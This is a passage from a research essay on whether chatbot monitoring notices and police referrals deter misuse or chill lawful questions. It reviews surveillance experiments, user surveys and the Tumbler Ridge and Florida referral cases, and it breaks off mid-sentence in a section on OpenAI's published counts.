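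It is also unclear what the articles changed in readers. The surveillance version raised agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a separate five-point scale, while comfort with sharing opinions fell four times as far. Readers may already have believed they were watched, since agreement averaged 3.69 even after ordinary articles, and the reminder may have worked by drawing their attention to it. But the two versions of an article also differed in content. A reader might have plenty to say about an abortion ban but little about period-tracking apps, and report less comfort for that reason. The researchers also dropped two of the 19 topics because the surveillance version had not raised readers' sense of being watched, which may slightly inflate the estimates.

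Other features of the design could hide part of the effect. If the unease from one reminder lasted three days, it would also lower comfort at the next prompt, even an ordinary one, and shrink the measured gap. In focus groups the following spring, some of the 33 participants said they held back more in daily life than in the study because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues take this as a sign that the study underestimated chilling. The comments are weak support, because by then the participants knew what the study was about and had seen their own results.

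The model estimates an average effect of −0.17 for opinions, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If individual effects follow the bell curve the model assumes, about one person in six became more comfortable after reading about surveillance. The researchers call this a "warming effect" and suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by asserting it.

The most useful result for AI providers may come from the pretest of the materials with 2,974 Swiss internet users. The news articles raised people's sense of surveillance, but the notification about data use had no significant effect of its own. In the focus groups, a 24-year-old participant remembered once noticing that the wording of a notification had changed, and added, "I didn't really think about it either." A provider's monitoring notice is more like the data-use notification than a news article.

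### A reminder and a promise in Kazakhstan

People in Kazakhstan have more to fear from the state than Swiss readers of an article about apps. In 2019 the government briefly made people install software that let it decrypt their internet traffic, and in January 2022 it put down mass protests, with hundreds of deaths and thousands of arrests. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023 and randomly assigned each of them one of three introductions. One said that the government might be able to see what people do online, another promised that encryption would keep the answers confidential, and the third contained only the standard instructions.

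Respondents then said whether they thought it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid Western sanctions, and to invade Ukraine. A harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week served as a check. They could choose "prefer not to answer" for any question. With the standard instructions, 29 per cent declined the question about protest, and 32 per cent declined each of the questions about sanctions and Ukraine.

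The reminder of surveillance raised the share of refusals by 3.3 percentage points on average, and had no effect on the question about working hours. The increase was 4.2 points for the question about protest and 2.5 to 3.1 points for the two about Russia. Taken separately, the effect was not significant for the sanctions question and borderline for the invasion question. Karpa's main table gives the average effect as 0.003, which must be a misprint because the raw percentages agree with the 3.3 points in his text.

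The standard error he reports, 0.9 points, is about what one gets by treating the 15,075 answers as independent, although each person gave three. People who decline one political question probably tend to decline the others. In the worst case, where everyone either answers all three or declines all three, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the effect would be barely distinguishable from zero. So the reminder probably did lead some people to decline questions, but the size of the effect is less certain than the reported standard error suggests.

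The promise of privacy did not reduce refusals, which were 0.3 points higher than with the standard instructions, essentially no difference. Karpa suggests that losing privacy may affect people more than gaining it, and that the promise may have made less of an impression because it seemed much like the ordinary instructions. Respondents may also have doubted the promise. The survey company paid them through their phone numbers, in a country where SIM cards are tied to an identity document, and people who distrust the state have little reason to trust a paragraph about encryption. It is also possible that any mention of privacy brings surveillance to mind. In *Sharing is Daring*, an experiment on consent to data storage, prominent notices and choices could themselves trigger the conformity that privacy law is meant to prevent.

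Karpa tested a reminder alone and a reassurance alone, but no group received both. A chatbot company's notice typically combines them, stating that the company monitors conversations and then setting out limits, for example that it refers only imminent threats to the police. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reassurance softens the effect of a reminder that comes with it. The result does count against the idea that a general promise of confidentiality will bring hesitant people back.

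The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 among the rest. Karpa thinks the followers of foreign media know better which questions are risky. He also notes another possible explanation. Their refusal rates were about 12 points lower in general, and the others may already have been declining so often that a reminder could not add much. Higher education, his other marker of an informed public, made no significant difference.

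### Who watches, and for what reason

For *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq and studied how willing they were to voice an opinion. She was testing the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, this pattern appeared among people who supported government surveillance and, more weakly, among those who merely tolerated it. Support for surveillance was not randomly assigned, so some other trait that supporters share could explain the pattern.

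In *Cookies and Content Moderation* (2023), Stoycheff gave 540 Americans a website's privacy policy that mentioned either cookies, which track visitors, or content moderation. Both policies made people feel worse, but only the one mentioning cookies led to political chilling. Telling people that national security required the practice eased some of their fear but did not reduce the chilling. If this carries over to chatbots, recording questions may discourage lawful users more than refusing to answer them, and explaining the good reasons for the records may not help much.

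Strycharz and Segijn (2024), in *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising*, combined a survey of 334 people with an experiment on 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands. They compared online profiling with watermarking, which hides a signal in a broadcast so that a nearby device can recognise what is playing. Chilling came mostly from watermarking and was more common among the Americans. Watermarking may seem more intrusive because it is used in the home and is less familiar than profiling. The Dutch may have been less affected because their data protection law is stronger, but the comparison can't confirm this, since the two countries differ in many other ways. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), the watchers were other users rather than an institution. People who shared a chatbot account left out sensitive details because the others might see them.

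One experiment found no chilling. In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught some of 500 mostly female Austrian students facts about data collection and others how to protect their privacy. Neither lesson had a significant effect on their behaviour, and those who learned the facts reported less chilling over time. This gives some reason to doubt that explaining data practices necessarily frightens people. However, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. With a control group and two lesson groups of equal size, it would usually detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The effect on opinions in the Swiss experiment was about 0.13, calculated from the variances that Festic and colleagues report, so a trial of 500 people would probably have missed it.

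### What people say they do

Surveys produce much larger numbers. For *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney surveyed 1,212 American internet users in March 2014, nine months after the Snowden disclosures. They read descriptions of threats and said how they would respond, so their answers are self-reports about hypothetical situations.

| Imagined situation | Less likely to speak or write on some topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
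|---|---|---|---|
| They receive a legal threat | 75% | 81% | 59% |
| The government monitors online activity | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| A friend receives a legal threat | – | 76% | 77% |
| A vague law bans cyberbullying | 39% | 69% | answers evenly spread |
| An internet company monitors online activity | – | 61% | 65% |

The order of the rows is more informative than the percentages. People expected to react more to the government than to a company, and more to a threat addressed to them than to a law in general. The friend's letter had almost as much effect as government monitoring, so hearing that a chatbot company reported one user to the police might unsettle many people the company never contacted. However, the friend's letter was about illegal downloads, which may explain why so many people said they would search more carefully.

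Penney also asked what people would do if the legal threat was mistaken. Only 34 per cent would contest it, 36 per cent would not and the rest did not know. Of the others, 81 per cent cited the cost of a legal challenge. That supports Schauer's argument that innocent people are not much reassured by their innocence when proving it is expensive.

The percentages are hard to take literally. In this survey, 78 per cent said they would search more carefully if the government was watching, whereas American searches for sensitive terms fell by only about 5 per cent when people learned that it was. Some of the gap is a matter of definition, because a careful person may still search, but with milder words. Some of it probably comes from the questions, because asking people whether surveillance would make them more careful makes "yes" seem the sensible answer, and they can say it without changing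 what they do.

*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) examines whether a strong need to use the internet protects people from self-inhibition. Deterrence theory's decision rule suggests it should, because someone who needs an answer will accept more risk to get it. The researchers surveyed 898 people from the Swiss panel at the end of the six-week experiment. Those who noticed surveillance more often, or expected worse consequences from being online, reported more self-inhibition. Neither association was weaker among people who had a stronger need to search, share opinions or disclose information, or who felt that others expected them to do so.

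This is also self-reported evidence from a single survey, and the researchers point out that holding back may itself lead people to expect bad consequences. The question about holding back named surveillance as the reason, so it could not record people who held back for other reasons. Respondents' needs also varied little, with some 87 per cent reporting a strong need to search for information and fewer than 8 per cent a strong need to share opinions. The main limitation is that the survey measured a general need to search the internet, while Daoust-Braun and colleagues suspect that an immediate need for a particular answer matters more. People with a stronger need to share opinions or personal information did report less self-inhibition overall, but that need did not change how strongly they reacted to surveillance.

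### Small effects and large numbers

When a randomised experiment found an effect on something close to behaviour, the effect was a few percentage points. Whether that matters depends on how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people each have one sensitive but lawful question for a chatbot every month. If a reminder of monitoring stopped 3 per cent of them from asking, three million questions a month would go unasked. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his 2025 book, Penney writes that the threat of surveillance chilled "tens of millions of people, maybe more". His evidence is the fall in Wikipedia traffic, which is measured in page views, not people, so the number is a guess.

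There are better arguments for taking small effects seriously. Festic and colleagues point out that their participants already lived with constant data collection, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. The total effect of surveillance could be much larger, but researchers can't test this by randomly assigning people to live without it. Büchi and colleagues suppose that the small drops may also accumulate if each new scandal arrives before people have recovered from the last.

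A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. In Kazakhstan, about 70 per cent of people answered each political question when they got no reminder. Refusals rose by 3.3 points with the reminder, so about one answer in twenty was lost, mainly from people who followed foreign news. The share of respondents who called the invasion of Ukraine unjustified fell by 4.2 points with the reminder, while the share who called it justified rose by 0.9. These are raw differences and may be partly due to chance, but if it is mainly critics who stop answering, a small loss of answers distorts measured public opinion more than its size suggests.

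One objection to multiplying the effect by a population is that this works only if the effect lasts, and participants in these experiments answered questions minutes after the reminder. In the Swiss study, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, even though most participants had read about surveillance a dozen times. Comfort with disclosing information fell over the same period, and the topics kept changing, so neither trend is strong evidence about whether the effect accumulates. But no experiment has yet shown the long decline that the theory predicts. Another objection is that multiplying a 0.17-point drop in comfort by a population doesn't give a number of people affected.

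The questions people hold back after a reminder may also be the least important ones. If people weigh benefits against risks, a mild reminder will mostly stop those who were only mildly curious, and many of them can look elsewhere. The survey by Daoust-Braun and colleagues is the only evidence here against this, and it is too weak to settle the matter. The researchers chose the topics in these experiments. An experiment that recruited people with a pressing question of their own, such as a new diagnosis or a worrying discovery in a child's bedroom, would test this directly.

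A monitoring notice with only a small chilling effect can still stop more lawful questions than attempts at misuse, because most people who ask sensitive questions mean no harm. If 100 of 10,000 sensitive requests are attempts at misuse, and a notice stops 30 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the rest, it prevents 30 attempts and 297 lawful questions, or about ten questions for each attempt. Many people would accept that trade-off if the attempts were frauds on pensioners and the ten questions were idle or easy to ask elsewhere. They might not if one of the ten came from someone with nowhere else to ask.

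## What chatbot users believe about monitoring, and what they hold back

In the Swiss and Kazakh experiments, researchers reminded participants of surveillance. Chatbot users rarely get such a reminder while they type, so monitoring can deter or chill only those who already know about it and believe it happens. Surveys and interviews published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that most users know little about who can read their chats, and that many people confide in chatbots anyway, including some who say they worry about privacy.

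### What users know

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the terms of five chatbot providers, all of which reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google warns users of this inside the product, telling them in Gemini not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

Users of the other services have to learn about human review from the policy, and few read it. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice*, recruiting them through social media and personal contacts. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents averaged 2.38 on whether they review a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, and 2.30 on whether they feel well informed about its data practices before they start. Most of the sample were graduates under 35, so the figures may not hold for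 other users.

Tests of specific knowledge give similar results. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, which the company ran in June 2026, asked whether people knew six facts about chats, including that employees can review them and that courts or the police can subpoena them. Only 25 per cent knew about subpoenas, and 43 per cent knew none of the six facts. DuckDuckGo benefits from the finding that people know little, because it offers a private chatbot, Duck.ai, and recommends it in the same article. But respondents who are shown a fact and asked whether they knew it have some reason to say yes, which would make the public look better informed than it is.

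The six facts did not include automatic scanning of chats or police referrals that companies make on their own initiative, so the survey does not show how many people know about the kind of monitoring most likely to deter a misuser.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, conducted in the summer of 2024 by researchers with no privacy product to promote. Of these users, 54 per cent did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, and another 10 per cent believed that companies did not. Only 14 per cent knew that they could opt out.

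Some users also underestimate who can see their chats, while others overestimate it. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people about using chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly assumed that American health privacy law protected their conversations. One participant hesitated when asked about legal protection, then said she didn't think there was any. In a study of reproductive health, a woman in Tennessee said that anyone asking about abortion in a state that bans it should assume "those data are going straight to the authorities". If people act on how certain they are of being watched, she will hold back more than the real risk warrants, and those who assume the law protects them will hold back less.

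### Which uses of their chats worry people

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users how they felt about other people getting their chats. Eighty-two per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The users considered these conversations as sensitive as their browsing history, more sensitive than email, and less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

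Earlier in the survey, each person read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them. Across all 9,000 scenarios, the average was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

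| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told of the collection, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told but not asked, instead of asked for consent | −0.4* | +0.2* |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1* |
| Recipient is a government agency, instead of a hospital | −0.2* | +0.7* |
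| Purpose is fighting terrorism, instead of improving the product | −1.4* | +0.5* |

*Not statistically significant.

Collection without the user's knowledge worried people most, closely followed by sharing data with identifying details left in. Who received the data and for what purpose made no detectable difference. The published standard errors imply that sending data to a government agency rather than a hospital would raise concern by at most about three points, so sample size alone doesn't explain the lack of a detectable difference.

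I would not conclude from this that police referral leaves users unmoved.

No scenario mentioned the police, an arrest or any other consequence for the user. Only about one scenario in 56 combined a government agency with the fight against terrorism, and the analysis estimated their effects separately, not together. People who rate 30 similar scenarios in a row may also stop noticing the details, which would shrink every difference in the table. The paper's appropriateness figures for China are identical to those for a big technology company, evidently because of a copying mistake, so the finding that the country made no difference depends on the concern ratings.

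The second row is the most relevant to monitoring notices. Participants minded collection no more when they were only told about it than when they were asked for permission. Telling people about monitoring may therefore make it a little more acceptable, but Tran and colleagues did not measure whether people who had been told would type as freely.

### Questions that people keep back

Interviews give a better idea of what people leave out and why. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Six knew that the government might subpoena their conversations, and nine worried about government access or surveillance. One imagined that certain prompts raise "red flags" and that the user's IP address would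 then show they were in Texas.

Fifteen of the 18 participants had deliberately withheld something, such as their name, their age or a detail of their health. Some asked a general question instead of a personal one and accepted a general answer. Another participant in Tennessee said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't". When she signed up for the study, she rated her concern about privacy at only 2 out of 10. A survey of general attitudes would have counted her as unworried, even though she decided not to ask a lawful question.

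Even so, 15 of the 18 felt comfortable or neutral about discussing reproductive health with a chatbot. Abortion was the main exception. Six of the eight people in restrictive states who discussed the subject said they would not ask a chatbot about it, mostly because they feared the law. In states where abortion is legal, four of nine said the same, some because they preferred other sources. These groups are too small for a reliable comparison, but the reasons people gave are consistent with a chilling effect that depends on the consequences they expect.

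The proportions can't be generalised, because Kaleva and colleagues chose participants to balance high and low concern about privacy. They also interviewed only people who had used a chatbot for this purpose, which excluded anyone too frightened to start.

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 adults in Asia, Europe and North America who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI character. Seven worried about surveillance by the platform. Some felt constantly watched, which they attributed to moderators silently joining group chat rooms and software censoring messages. One participant feared that someone would report her for expressing political dissatisfaction. More participants (11) worried that friends, relatives or colleagues might see their conversations.

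These worries seldom kept people quiet for long. All 17 became more open as they grew attached to the character, and one said of his AI partner, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day". In deterrence theory's terms, he gains so much from the conversation that a moderate risk doesn't deter him. Others found safer ways to continue, such as inventing a persona or hiding their location. One ran her AI partner on her own computer, a form of displacement also open to fraudsters.

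### People who confide freely

In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32 per cent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from people close to them or from a professional such as a doctor. The figure was 56 per cent among self-described AI enthusiasts, and 43 per cent among parents with children at home, against 25 per cent of users without. Many people could easily meet this criterion, because almost everyone has something they would not tell a parent or a colleague. The figures also don't measure how dangerous the information would be if others obtained it.

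*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a university survey by Rainie and Husser for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found much the same among people who use AI for company or support. Of the 1,000 such Americans questioned in May 2026, 39 per cent had told AI things they would not tell other people.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center also published some of what these people said they confide. One person with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot about considering suicide but does not tell a therapist, for fear of being forced into hospital. If this person learned that a chatbot company reviews such conversations and may call for help, the same fear could stop them from telling the chatbot too.

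Another respondent puts "insane questions" to AI because "actual people would take me seriously and think I'm dangerous". A classifier might also flag the questions as dangerous, which would probably be a false positive. A third respondent refused to repeat a childhood secret in the survey because "people are going to read this", apparently without considering that people might read the chat too. These are only three answers from a selection, but all three users seem to assume that no person with power over them is reading their chats.

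DuckDuckGo also asked how people felt about companies using their conversations to train AI. Fifty-eight per cent were uncomfortable with it, and 30 per cent were very uncomfortable. Only 14 per cent mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. The training question did not cover staff reading chats or reporting users, and discomfort does not show that anyone would type less.

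### Ignorance or indifference

Tran and colleagues describe a "stark disconnect" between what people say about privacy and what they do. Although 82 per cent of their participants called chats sensitive, 47 per cent had asked ChatGPT about health, 35 per cent about personal finances and 27 per cent about mental health. At least 29 per cent must have both called chats sensitive and asked about health, since the two figures add up to 129 per cent.

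That combination is less contradictory than it sounds, since patients also consider their medical records sensitive and still talk to their doctors. Chatbot users do withhold some information. More than nine in ten of the British users in Grosse and Ebert's survey never gave a chatbot their passwords or bank details at work, and 95 per cent of Gumusel's respondents were reluctant to share a credit card number. Users seem to guard information a thief could use more carefully than information a reviewer could misread. Leaving out their names also does little to hide users from a company that has their email addresses and payment cards.

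Part of the gap is still real. People may confide because they do not know who can read their chats, or they may know or suspect that others can and not mind enough to stop.

The surveys of what users know support the first explanation, ignorance. If that explanation is right, publicity about monitoring should reduce sensitive questions, even if companies change nothing. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25 per cent of users know that the police can obtain their chats, and that these users ask 4 per cent fewer sensitive questions as a result. Monitoring then suppresses 1 per cent of all such questions. If everyone found out, it would suppress 4 per cent. Misusers who had not known would also have a new reason to stop, so deterrence should grow along with the chilling effect.

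If users are indifferent to monitoring, publicising it should change little for either group, and several findings point this way. Tran's participants already doubted that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 out of 100 on average, and they went on using ChatGPT. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, those who knew most about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful. One of them kept such conversations almost entirely to Claude because of its maker's reputation for privacy, so knowing more may lead people to switch companies without making them hold back. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises research on chatbots in group chats, which found that even well-informed users typically kept using them because they were useful.

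Comparing users who know about monitoring with those who don't can't show whether that knowledge makes people hold back. Heavy users probably learn more about chatbots and also confide more in them, which would make the knowledge look harmless. Some people may also have stopped using chatbots because they learned about monitoring, and surveys of users would miss them.

The interviews on reproductive health suggest that both explanations hold, for different subjects. The same people who didn't mind a company storing their questions about menopause would not ask about abortion, where they could imagine being prosecuted. News that companies keep chats may therefore change little, but news of an arrest that relied on them could stop people from asking about the few subjects where they fear arrest themselves. This prediction rests on a small and unrepresentative group, but it fits the evidence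 that the certainty of being caught deters people only when being caught has consequences.

None of these studies recruited people who meant harm. The nearest group is the quarter of Grosse and Ebert's respondents who had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They said they did it for entertainment, to test the chatbot's limits or to get information, in about equal numbers, and one was writing a book with a gory scene. If a company announced that it reports such attempts and the number of attempts then fell, much of the drop would come from curious people.

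### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have varied a monitoring notice on an AI service and measured what people then typed. In the closest randomised work, *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool tested a notice about AI training. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers told some players that their choices would train an AI. Most of those who could read more about this chose not to, and they then played like people who knew nothing about it. Those who did read more about it rejected unfair offers more often.

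Treiman and colleagues conclude that a disclosure changes behaviour only when people engage with it. If so, a notice that users overlook in the terms of use would neither deter misuse nor chill legitimate use. But the players chose whether to read the disclosure, and people who care about fairness may be more likely both to read it and to reject an unfair offer. In a second experiment, a detailed disclosure had about the same effect as a brief one, so companies have little reason to expect a longer notice to do more.

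Interrupting people as they type seems to make them pay more attention to privacy. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students office tasks to do with a copy of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students focused on the work and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as a name or phone number, a panel appeared and offered to disguise those details. The students then protected more information, sometimes by hand. The personal details were invented, and because every student saw the panel second, practice may explain some of the change. *Disclose with Care* (2026) randomly assigned 188 people to versions of a chatbot interview on a sensitive subject. Those who could edit their answers afterwards with AI help gave away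 fewer identifying details, and the quality of the data held up. Both tools prompted people to remove identifying details without telling them that anyone was watching.

In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, the computer scientist Koustuv Saha (2025) predicts that people will censor themselves once they believe that chatbots record them. He cites his own research on social media, in which some participants who knew that researchers were monitoring them posted less and expressed fewer emotions, but he offers no data on chatbots. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports the anger of many users after OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may pass threats against others to the police. Angry posts do not show whether anyone asked ChatGPT less, but OpenAI's records from the weeks before and after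 the disclosure might.

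## Bans, police referrals and repeat offenders at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have records of what people typed before and after monitoring made the news, which outside researchers lack. The companies publish a small part of this information, mostly total numbers of reports and legal demands, along with descriptions of misuse they stopped. OpenAI also explained one case in some detail after reporters learned that its staff had banned a user who later killed eight people.

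### The ban before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a young Canadian woman. Employees reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They closed it but did not contact the police. Eight months later, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. She was 18, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

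In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy wrote that reviewers in June 2025 did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who poses an imminent danger may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary writes that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

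OpenAI had changed the criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention anyone reviewing earlier bans under the new criteria. If nobody did, the change protected people only from users the software flagged afterwards.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives the current threshold for police referral as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Moving from planning to risk lets reviewers act on less evidence, so they will refer more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent talk, and that five belong to future attackers. If the old threshold leads to 100 referrals and finds two of the five, while the new one leads to 1,000 and finds four, the police hear about two more attackers and 898 more people who would not have attacked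 anybody. Many people would accept that tradeoff after Tumbler Ridge, but it gives lawful users with alarming questions a reason to worry.

The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed her second account, which the company found only after the police had released her name. It then gave that account to the police. Canadian ministers considered the lack of a referral a failure and threatened to regulate chatbots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

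How much ChatGPT helped the shooter is in dispute. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she relied on it heavily to plan the shooting. O'Leary says only that reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning in the account they banned, and does not describe the contents of the shooter's second account.

### Whether a notice could have deterred her

This user opened another account after being banned in June 2025, even though a ban is a much stronger signal than a notice. OpenAI says that a ban makes clear to users that they have crossed a line, so she had good reason to believe that someone at the company had noticed her.

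One case can't show that bans fail to deter misuse. The public knows about her ban only because of her crime, and a user who stopped after being banned would never appear in the news. Most banned users may stop, for all anyone outside OpenAI can tell.

Still, it is hard to think of a threat in a notice that would have deterred her. Prosecution means little to someone who doesn't expect to survive, and under deterrence theory's decision rule, a person with almost nothing to lose will accept any risk. She might have feared that the police would stop her before she began, but that fear is a reason to keep quiet about the plan, not necessarily to drop it.

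Monitoring notices affect people planning attacks differently from fraudsters. A fraudster wants the chatbot to write something for him, so if a notice stops him typing, he loses part of what he needs. Someone planning an attack may only be talking about it, and that talk alerts the company. If a notice had persuaded this woman to tell ChatGPT nothing, OpenAI would have had nothing to flag or refer to the police. Nothing would have been lost in June 2025, because OpenAI made no referral. The lower the threshold for referral, the more referrals are lost when dangerous people stay silent.

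The second account could be an example of this. If she wrote more cautiously there because of the ban, that was restrictive deterrence, and the ban made her harder to find. If she wrote as before, OpenAI's software failed to detect her. OpenAI and the police have the transcripts that would show which happened.

### Arrests that began with a flag

News reports in August, September and October 2026 described three arrests that followed a report from an AI company. The first was of a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) that OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers reported them to the FBI, and the FBI passed them to the county sheriff about six days before the man's arrest.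 The second arrest was in Brazil, where a man had talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, as Küstür (2026) reported in *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu*.

*ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an OECD database entry with AI-generated text, concludes that OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm in the first case. It may well have done so, but through police action, since the possibility of a report had not deterred the man from repeatedly describing his plan to a company that could read it. The reviewers also could not check his claims. He told the chatbot he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and his lawyer later said that he owned no guns, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

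In the third case, deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman who had allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them and reported them to the police. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the deputies detained her at home without incident. The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

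Tom's Hardware confirmed the charge in court records, according to its reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). It falls under a Florida law on written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The account of the flag and the review comes only from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not commented by early October. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that the sequence resembles the safeguards Anthropic describes in public, but that this does not prove the company handled her conversation under its emergency procedure.

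The sheriff said that the woman used AI like a "diary". If that is true, she probably thought nobody would read her messages, so the possibility of a report could not have deterred her. But she gave this description after her arrest, so it is poor evidence of what she believed on 26 September. It was also a natural defence, because people write things in a diary that they do not mean.

The sheriff also used the case to warn users that they are "never truly anonymous". Press reaction was mixed. Wilkins put "Watch what you tell Claude" under his headline, but conceded that Anthropic was at least trying to avoid another Tumbler Ridge. Tech Times UK cautioned that the case does not show that Claude routinely reports private conversations. A Slashdot reader wrote sarcastically about being kept safe from "thought crimes". A handful of articles and comments can't show how the public reacted, let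 alone whether anyone typed less afterwards.

### Chats as evidence

The analyst in Florida pleaded guilty to three charges. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. Detectives compared his AI chat logs with the text messages he had sent to his former girlfriend, according to 虎嗅网, which describes the case as the first to use AI chats as key evidence.

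Chats can end up in court even if the company never flagged them. Under OpenAI's policy on government data requests (2026), American police need a search warrant or its equivalent to see what a user typed, and a subpoena or similar order to get details such as a name or payment record. OpenAI tells users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids telling them or doing so would be dangerous or counterproductive. In an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, it may disclose data without a warrant.

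In civil cases, chat transcripts often count against the AI company. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* describes a father who is suing Google over his son's death and quotes the son's last exchanges with Gemini. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line several times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's allegations that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that a safety team reviewed it the next day, but that the company failed to suspend his access or warn the people he had named. Suits like hers give companies a reason to refer more people to the police, even if doing so makes other people less willing to use chatbots.

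This use of transcripts probably does not deter much crime. Transcripts make it easier to convict people the police have already identified, but the evidence for deterrence concerns the chance of being caught. Lawful users have more to fear from transcripts, for example if they expect a custody dispute or a prosecution over an abortion.

### What the published counts measure

OpenAI publishes more figures than it used to, and nearly all of them are rising.

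| What OpenAI counted | Earlier figures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety reports | 947 (January–June 2024), 75,027 (January–June 2025) | 126,597 (January–June 2026) |
| Government demands for account details | 224 (July–December 2025) | 620 (January–June 2026) |
| Government demands for content | 75 (July–December 2025) | 146 (January–June 2026) |
| Emergency requests from governments | 10 (July–December 2025) | 28 (January–June 2026) |
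| Police referrals | No comparable figure | Over 200 (July–September 2026) |

OpenAI sends its child-safety reports to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards them to the police. The number of reports rose about 79-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and by another 69 per cent in the following year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. If each report represented one offender and OpenAI caught a constant share of offenders, this rise would mean that monitoring deters nobody.

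Neither assumption holds. The number of reports is a product of several things:

reports = users × share who attempt misuse × share of attempts detected × reports per detected attempt

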